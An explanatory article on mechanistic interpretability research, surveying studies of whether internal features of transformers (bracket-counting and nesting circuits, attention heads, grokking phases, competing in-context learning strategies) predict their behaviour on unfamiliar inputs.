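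Suppose two models each contain both counting and nesting. In the first, counting pushes the verdict with a strength of 3 and nesting with a strength of 1. In the second, the strengths are reversed. Both models judge every familiar string correctly, even with either mechanism removed. On ")(", counting pushes towards valid and nesting towards invalid, so the first model's score is 3 − 1 = 2, or valid, and the second's is 1 − 3 = −2, or invalid. Measuring the strengths on familiar strings would tell the models apart, but it would predict their verdicts on ")(" only if the strengths stay the same on unfamiliar strings.

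### 270 models and three rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on this task. The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, starting weights, order of training data, and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. All the strings had an even number of brackets, so "(()" illustrates the rules but was not one of them. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

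The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts and improper nesting. A model that counts should accept them all, and a model that checks nesting should reject them all. The first-symbol rule rejects the roughly 55% that begin with ")".

Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90% (only three rejected all 1,000), and 18 followed the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues conclude that models fall into distinct groups rather than along a continuum. Their plots of the models' verdicts show clear groups, but 158 models fit none of the three descriptions above exactly. The number of layers mattered a lot. No one-layer model learned nesting, two-layer models leaned towards it most, and three-layer models varied widely.

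The first-symbol rule accepts all the valid familiar strings but also half of the invalid ones, so it would be right only 75% of the time. The 18 first-symbol models were right on at least 99% of familiar strings, so something else must contribute to their answers there. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, whereas every one-layer model with weight decay learned to count. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol stage earlier in training.

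Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the first-symbol rule is a vestigial circuit, which the model learns early and later learns to suppress, but only on familiar strings. Weight decay would normally remove such a circuit.

This hypothesis about the models' internals rests only on their verdicts, since the researchers didn't locate the circuit. A simpler possibility is that a model might accept a string if the counts are equal *and* it begins with "(". On familiar strings this gives the same answers as counting, because every familiar string with equal counts is nested and so begins with "(". The unfamiliar strings always have equal counts, so the verdict on them would depend only on the first symbol. This explanation wouldn't require any mechanism to suppress the first-symbol rule. Under either explanation, removing that rule should leave the answers on familiar strings almost unchanged.

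### Attention patterns that predict nesting

Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. A string of length $n$ is properly nested if

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j.$$

In "())(()", the difference $o(j) - c(j)$ is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so the third bracket violates the second condition. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate such violations from the other brackets when the model reads the end of the string. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of bracket.

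Some of these heads, called violation-detecting heads, attend to the violations. Many more are sign-matching heads, which attend to the violations if the last bracket is a violation and to the other brackets if it isn't. In "())(()", a violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket and a sign-matching head would attend to the other five.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The sign is reliable but incomplete, because 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. The researchers also predicted which rule new models would follow. These scores are the probability that a model in the nesting group ranks above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance:

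| Basis of the prediction | New models, known training settings | New models, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other models with the same training settings are available, those settings are the best guide to how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and there is little need to examine its internals. The settings are nearly useless for prediction when they are new, but the model's attention patterns still help.

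### Prediction without a supporting cause

To test whether the models use these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on unfamiliar strings was much larger, and its direction depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer strings after the ablation, as expected if those heads support nesting. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so these heads had been making the models less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though their presence predicts it.

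That reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings consistently attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour someone making a prediction could observe, ablation tended to weaken nesting in models with either kind of head.

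Across models, the effects of ablating attention patterns had a correlation of only 0.24 between familiar and unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter and learned little about the effect of removing them on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the models contain redundant backup circuits, which compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. The measurements don't establish this, since the researchers didn't look for components that contribute more after the ablation. A counting mechanism that was already active before the ablation could instead explain the small loss on familiar strings. A head that attends equally to every bracket can average them so that opening and closing brackets cancel out, which is enough to tell whether their counts are equal.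 A model needs only equal counts to judge a familiar string, so it could lose its information about nesting and still get nearly all of them right.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which are the same word in the training sentences. The two verbs differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

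All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main auxiliary. The published scores imply that about 45 of these 59 models favoured the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Yet ablating the heads changed performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and left familiar accuracy unchanged. The heads are a moderately good sign of the rule, with no detectable role in carrying it out. (Something else might compensate for them, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think so.)

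A sign like this needs to be validated on many similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known, which the developer of a single large model rarely has.

### Checking that the usual mechanism is at work

Researchers with only one model can instead ask which of its answers to trust. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's predictions can be classified as correct or incorrect from its attention patterns alone. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether using features with a known causal role helps. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks.

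Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simplified account of how the model does a task. For the Mary-and-John sentences, the account includes a variable for whether the right name came first or second. The researchers find directions in the residual stream that carry this variable by searching for ones where swapping the value between two runs changes the answer as the account predicts.

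Suppose the model then completes an unfamiliar sentence with the second name. The researchers copy the variable from this run into runs on several familiar sentences that the model completed correctly. If the variable really holds the value "second", the model should now give the second name in those sentences too. With $k$ familiar sentences, the score is

$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer after copying matches the prediction in sentence } i\}.$$

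If nine out of ten match, the score is 0.9. If few match, the model's original answer probably didn't come from the usual mechanism, so the method rates it as likely to be wrong. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers to learn from.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives: the probability that the model gave its own answer, and a classifier trained to detect correct answers from the activations at the prompt's last token. These are some of the results on unfamiliar inputs, where each score is the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one:

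| Change to the inputs | Model's confidence (best version) | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John task with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Questions about prices in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Factual questions after different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

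Counterfactual simulation predicted behaviour best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings. Its lead was small on multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law. The researchers knew only the mechanism for handling the format these questions share. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence predicted behaviour slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 against 0.79).

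They also tried value probing, which takes less compute. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. This method was usually worse. Some features in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

### Whether the two studies conflict

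The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues predict which rule each of several models will follow, while Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are correct. Features with a causal role can be better predictors in general even if some features without a causal role are also informative.

Huang and colleagues hold as a general principle that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The heads in the question-forming models seem to be a counterexample, but a weak one, because about a quarter of the models with such a head favoured the wrong rule.

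A bigger limitation of counterfactual simulation is that it relies on the familiar mechanism still being the right one. That held in Huang and colleagues' tests, which changed only irrelevant details. An item priced at 5 lies between 2 and 8 whether the currency is dollars or lira. But a model that has learned to count brackets can run its usual computation correctly on ")(" and still wrongly judge it balanced. Counterfactual simulation would probably rate that verdict as reliable, because it can detect when a mechanism breaks down on an unfamiliar input but not when the mechanism has been following the wrong rule all along.

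The same problem affects predictions based on shared components. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that models generalise better between formats that engage more of the same components. It doesn't identify the algorithm those components implement, and its authors say they can't yet explain the relationship. Shared components could transfer a flawed rule between formats as easily as a sound one.

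Detecting the wrong rule requires inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. *Position* (2026), which argues that the science of AI should study how models develop during training, proposes as a standard for interpretability that an account of a mechanism should predict behaviour on inputs that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. The improperly nested strings provide such a test for counting and nesting. However, someone has to think of the competing rule before they can design the test.

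### How memorised answers and a general method coexist

Training can produce several mechanisms because it reinforces whatever improves predictions on the training data and doesn't necessarily remove an old mechanism when a new one appears. The best-documented example is grokking, where a model fits its training data early but only much later starts to answer new questions correctly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock face with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it got most of the other sums wrong until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times.

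The finished model used the same kind of trigonometric method as the Clock, with five circles. Knowing this, the researchers could look for the method earlier in training. They deleted the five circles' contributions to the logits and measured the damage on the *training* sums. Memorised answers don't depend on these five circles in particular, so the damage should be small if the model is relying on memory and large if it is relying on the general method. Training went through three phases:

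| Passes through the data | Inside the model | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general method grows beside the memorised answers | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

During the middle phase, the model relied increasingly on the general method, but its errors on training sums and new sums hardly changed. The method was largely in place by the end of that phase, but accuracy on new sums jumped only as the memorising components disappeared. Presumably these components had been adding noise to the logits for sums they had not stored.

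Weight decay drives the last phase. Both mechanisms fit the training sums, but the general method uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The models didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers explained grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a model that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

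### Competing strategies for learning from the prompt

Memorisation can also displace a general method, even with plenty of data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how models pick up a pattern from the prompt. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it.

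A model can predict the next symbol by working out which of the memorised training chains the prompt resembles, or by estimating the probabilities from the prompt alone. In either case, it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs, which gives four algorithms. The one that estimates from pairs predicts that symbol $j$ will follow symbol $i$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + n_{ij}}{10 + n_i},$$

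where $n_i$ is how often $i$ has appeared so far with a symbol after it and $n_{ij}$ is how often that symbol was $j$. If "A" has appeared 20 times and "B" came next 14 times, the prediction is 15/30, or 50%. This algorithm works equally well on new chains, whereas memorised chains help mainly with sequences from the training set.

Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms reproduces a model's predictions almost exactly:

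$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_a w_a\, p_a, \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1 .$$

They fitted the weights $w_a$ on familiar chains only, then used them to predict the model's performance on new ones. The predictions tracked its actual performance throughout training. With 64 training chains, the model learned to estimate from pairs, then after about 1,000 training steps it slowly shifted towards using memorised chains, which are more accurate on the training data. As it shifted, it kept improving on familiar chains but got worse on new ones.

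Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the true probability of the next symbol is 0.70 on both a familiar chain and a new one:

| Prediction | Familiar chain | New chain |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised chains | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Estimate from the prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Equal mixture | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Mixture with 90% memorised | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Moving from the equal mixture to the mostly memorised one barely changes the prediction on the familiar chain but makes the prediction on the new chain much worse. The small difference between 0.70 and 0.66 still matters, because researchers could not infer the weights if the algorithms agreed exactly on familiar chains. The prediction for new chains is right only if the weights carry over to them. The weights evidently did carry over in these models, but the attention heads that changed their role on unfamiliar bracket strings show that we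 can't count on this.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why the weights change. They reduce the choice to a memorising strategy and a general one, and give the memorising strategy the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising fits the training data, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers fit the constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the models. Early in training $n$ is small, so the penalty outweighs the better fit and the model gives more weight to the simpler general strategy. As $n$ grows, this eventually reverses. When $\eta$ rises from −2 to 2, the weight on memorising rises from 12% to 88%.

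The formula has only three adjustable constants, one of them inside $\Delta K$, and it closely matched transformers' predictions on three kinds of task. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the shift to memorising takes disproportionately longer as the number of training tasks grows. But Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks and left unfamiliar ones to future work.

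The formula may explain why grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. In Nanda and colleagues' model, both mechanisms eventually fit the training sums almost perfectly, so $\Delta L$ would be close to zero and the difference in complexity would determine which mechanism the model used. Park and colleagues' models, however, could always reduce their loss by memorising. This is only an analogy, since Wurgaft and colleagues didn't apply their formula to grokking.

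Strategies that compete can also help each other develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found this in a task that models could solve either from their weights or from the prompt. The models eventually used a hybrid of the two strategies. Learning from the prompt may appear for a while partly because it shares components with the strategy that later replaces it.

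### When unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

In *Failure by Interference*, the study of parentheses that Queloz and Beckmann cite, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to finish lines of code such as "print(str(str(str(123", which needs four closing brackets. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it must predict the right one.

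All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four. The four GPT-2 models were always wrong when the line needed four. To find out why, the researchers measured how often each head's and neuron's direct contribution to the logits favours the correct token over the other three.

Most components were reliable at only one depth, if any. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, 27 were at least 70% accurate at one depth, six at two, and only one at all four. That head was almost always right and did better than the whole model, which averaged 96% accuracy.

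A neuron always writes along the same direction, and its activation determines only the sign and the strength. One neuron in CodeLlama promotes a single bracket when its activation is negative, and both three and four brackets when it is positive. It can help with a line that needs four brackets, but it also raises the logit for three. Many components are imprecise in this way, so getting the right answer depends on the sum of their contributions.

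Rai, Moran and colleagues therefore tried to repair the models by strengthening their reliable heads. They ranked heads by how many depths each handled and how selectively it promoted the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% for three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% at every depth, except that GPT-2 small still failed with four brackets.

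This can work because each token's logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Suppose the reliable heads add 3 to the correct token's logit and everything else adds 4 to a wrong token's. Multiplying the reliable heads' outputs by 1.5 raises their contribution to 4.5, and the correct token wins. The researchers say that faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones, but one could equally say that the sound ones are too weak. The experiment shows that the model already contained the information needed for the correct answer, but not that the faulty components caused the errors. Showing that would require removing them.

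Choosing heads by their importance to the task, as measured by activation patching, worked less well. Strengthening the top-ranked heads helped the larger models but not the three smaller GPT-2 models. Some of the heads that patching finds do intermediate work and don't write the answer. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening five of these along with ten reliable heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with none in common, brought accuracy to about 100%, so there was more than one way to repair the same error.

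Strengthening 20 heads had little effect on general programming ability in two of the three models tested, but raised the third model, Llama2-7b, from 11.6% to 17.1%. A similar change raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, although most of the gains in arithmetic were much smaller. The bracket prompts all follow one template and, at each depth, differ only in a three-digit number. The head that was right at every depth may therefore be less reliable in ordinary code, where brackets enclose more varied text.
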